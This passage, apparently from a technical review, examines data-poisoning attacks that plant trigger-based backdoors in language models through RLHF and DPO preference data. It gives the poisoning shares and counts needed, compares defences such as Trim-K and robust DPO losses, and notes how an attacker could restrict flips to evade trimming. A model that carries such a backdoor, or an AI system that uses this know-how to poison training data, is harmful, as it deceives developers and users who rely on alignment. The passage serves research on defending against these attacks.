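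With 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5%), the reward models preferred the harmful answer more than half the time when the trigger was present. A model that reversed all its judgements would score about 26%, so the reversal was almost complete when 5% of comparisons were poisoned. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so an ordinary test would have missed the attack.

It took more false comparisons to backdoor the tuned language models than the reward models. Rando and Tramèr collected the language models' answers to 224 prompts with and without the trigger, and scored them with a clean reward model. At both model sizes, the backdoor emerged when 5% of the comparisons were false and grew stronger at 10%. At 4%, the 7B reward model's accuracy with the trigger had already fallen to 30.4%, but the language models trained on it still gave mostly safe answers.

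Exploration probably explains much of this difference. PPO can reinforce a harmful answer only if the language model writes one, and the first stage has taught it to write safe ones. Each extra poisoned prompt gives the model another chance to write a harmful answer. Too little exploration therefore hinders the attacker here, whereas it helped in the attacks on ordinary agents because the agent never discovered the deception. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates some poison because it already has to handle disagreement among raters.

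A smaller share of poisoned data, 3%, was enough if PPO made two passes over the prompts or if the attacker targeted a single topic, although a backdoor for one topic carried over poorly to others. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not produce a backdoor that worked on new topics, even at 10%. The reinforcement learning stage thus makes the backdoor harder to plant but more general if the attack succeeds.

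These thresholds apply to one fairly simple attack. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that developers reuse the raters' prompts in the PPO stage and do not check the labels. Without that reuse, the trigger might never appear during PPO, and the attack would probably be harder.

Other work focuses on the reward model. *SAFER* (2025) summarises RLHFPoison and Best-of-Venom, two attacks from 2024 that degraded or biased reward models with small changes to the labels. It also describes an attack that needed to flip only 0.3% of the labels. Rando and Tramèr's results suggest reading such figures cautiously, because a corrupted reward model does not always produce a corrupted language model.

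### Direct preference optimisation under attack

DPO removes the stage that gave this protection. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in the 7B versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data. They report that attacks on PPO require poisoning at least 4%.

Some attacks on DPO are less successful. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs so that models would criticise AI unprompted whenever it came up. The attack succeeded 30% of the time with Pythia-2.8B and 7% with Qwen2.5-7B. The models had learned the poisoned preference, but it only partly affected what they wrote on new prompts.

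The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on relative probability. Suppose the attacker's answer and the honest answer each start with a probability of one in 1,000. If training cuts the honest answer to one in a million and leaves the attacker's unchanged, the attacker's answer becomes 1,000 times as likely as the honest one, but the model is no more likely to write it than before. The behaviour the attacker wanted may also help explain the low success rates, since criticising AI is a different task from answering a harmful request.

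*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models in eight scenarios and found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the effect of the attack. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and some triggers that never appeared in the training data still worked.

An ordinary user, not just a hired rater, can poison preference data. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), the attacker influences the model only by giving feedback on its answers. After DPO on 2,000 pairs, 10% of them poisoned, the planted claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-form ones, with no measurable change in general ability. Poison can also pass from one model to another. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) studies a small model that learns from human labels and then labels data for a stronger one. The stronger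 model behaved more harmfully as the poisoned share of the human labels rose from 5% to 20%.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

In the theorems, corruption is measured as the fraction of comparisons in the log that are poisoned. If a fixed number of false comparisons is enough to plant a backdoor, as it was with the cart's yellow sticker, adding clean comparisons lowers that fraction and so improves the guarantee, but the attack remains just as effective.

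Evidence from other kinds of language model training suggests that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. The same pattern held in fine-tuning.

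*SilentCall* (2026) separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data, using 161 fine-tuning runs on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, whatever their share. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold across the runs. The clean examples also taught the model to show the backdoor behaviour only when the trigger appeared.

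For preference data, it is still unclear whether a backdoor's strength depends more on the number of poisoned prompts or on their share of the dataset. The best evidence comes from Rando and Tramèr, who concluded that the share matters more. Two training passes over data with 3% of prompts poisoned produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though the language model saw more poisoned prompts in total. But the second pass repeated the same prompts, which is not the same as adding new ones. The relationship in *PoisonBench* cannot settle the question either, because in a dataset of fixed size a larger share also means a larger number.

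Both patterns could hold, at different stages of training. A reward model or a DPO-trained model can learn the trigger from a few hundred poisoned examples that no clean example contradicts. PPO has to find the harmful answers by trial and error, which may require the trigger to appear in a large enough share of its prompts. No known experiment has enlarged a preference dataset while holding the number of poisoned comparisons fixed, so this explanation is untested.

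### Robust losses against a targeted attack

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026; not the Yang and Xu of the offline methods) tested defences derived from theory on real human preferences, using 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. A frozen network turned each post into 384 numbers, and only a linear layer on top was trained, so the policy satisfied the theory's linearity assumption by design.

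In this setting, flipping a comparison's label shifts the gradient of its loss by βv, where v is the difference between the two answers' features. The shift stays the same throughout training, and its length does not depend on which answer the rater chose. A defender can therefore compute how much damage each flip could do without knowing which labels are false. The proposed defence, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons whose flips could do the most damage, where K is the assumed limit on the number of flips.

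An accompanying theorem bounds how far the learned parameters can be from those learned on clean data. Let δ be the largest shift among the comparisons that remain. With 30% of the labels flipped, the attack can still move the average gradient by 0.43δ. The bound divides this by the curvature of the loss in its flattest direction, which is at most δ²/1,536 with 384 features. Since δ cannot exceed 2, the bound is at least 329. The worst method in the targeted test ended up only 58 from the clean parameters, so the bound is too loose to be useful for these results.

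The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence, over 100 candidate answers, between each learned policy and one trained by plain DPO on clean data. Lower is better. Every attack flipped 30% of the labels. In the no-attack column, the defender knows that no labels are false.

| Loss | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the largest shifts | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
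| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Plain DPO with a pull to the starting policy | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same pull | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The noise-corrected loss that Chowdhury and others proposed in 2024 was the best method under random flips and the worst under targeted ones. It equals the clean loss on average if each label is flipped independently with probability ε. At ε = 0.3, its first updates follow each observed label 2.5 times as strongly as plain DPO does. This makes up for the labels that cancel out when flips are independent, but it also amplifies the effect of flips that an attacker has chosen to push in one direction.

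Trim-K worked very well against the attack that flips exactly the comparisons Trim-K removes. Under the targeted attack it did slightly worse than no defence, because it removed only 42% of the false comparisons and also removed many useful honest ones.

Most of the protection against targeted flips came from keeping the policy near its starting point, and trimming lowered the remaining difference by only 9%. WDPO, a loss designed for changes in the population of raters, did best, but its policy was almost as far from the clean one without an attack as with one. Its penalty also discourages moving away from the starting policy, so it probably resists the false labels partly by learning less from every label.

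This is a poor trade-off at lower levels of poisoning. The defence did more harm than the attack in smaller tests on three datasets with 5% targeted flips, where Trim-K with the pull had a divergence of 0.024 to 0.039, compared with 0.010 to 0.015 for plain DPO.

The targeted attack, from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), chooses flips that steer plain DPO towards a policy the attacker chooses. It does not account for trimming, so it is not adaptive. An attacker who knew about Trim-K could restrict the flips to comparisons that Trim-K keeps. The experiments also involved no text generation or triggers, and they measured closeness to the clean policy rather than the quality of answers.

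Yang and colleagues also tried a neural policy with only eight hidden units, for which the proof no longer holds because the shifts change during training. With 30% targeted flips, Trim-K with the pull had a divergence of 0.115, compared with 0.141 for the pull alone and 0.213 for plain DPO. The idea thus helped somewhat beyond the linear case, though the policy was far smaller than a language model.

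### Which assumption fails first

The theorem of Mandal and colleagues, like a regret bound, covers only performance on the original task. The trigger never appears in that task, so the theorem's measure of success is what fails first against a trigger.

If a designer corrects this by also counting prompts that contain the trigger, coverage fails. Suppose the reward depends on an answer's harmfulness and on a second feature, which equals the harmfulness if the prompt contains the trigger and zero otherwise. The second feature is zero in every honest comparison, so ξ is zero and the first bound is infinite. Honest comparisons may give harmfulness a weight of −2, but they provide no evidence about the second weight. If the poisoned comparisons set it to 4, the net weight on harmfulness is 2 when the trigger is present, and the model rewards harmful answers to those prompts.

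Trimmed maximum likelihood would probably not remove the poisoned comparisons. It discards the comparisons that fit the reward worst, and the poisoned ones fit well because they agree with one another much more than honest raters do. Rando and Tramèr's clean 7B reward model disagreed with honest raters on about 27% of the comparisons, so a filter that drops the worst-fitting 5% could end up dropping only honest ones.

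Without a trigger, the measure of success is appropriate, and coverage is the first obstacle. With 4,096 features, even the best possible coverage allows only about eight false comparisons in a log the size of Rando and Tramèr's. Linearity also fails when developers train the whole network. But the backdoor in the two-feature example works even though the reward is exactly linear.
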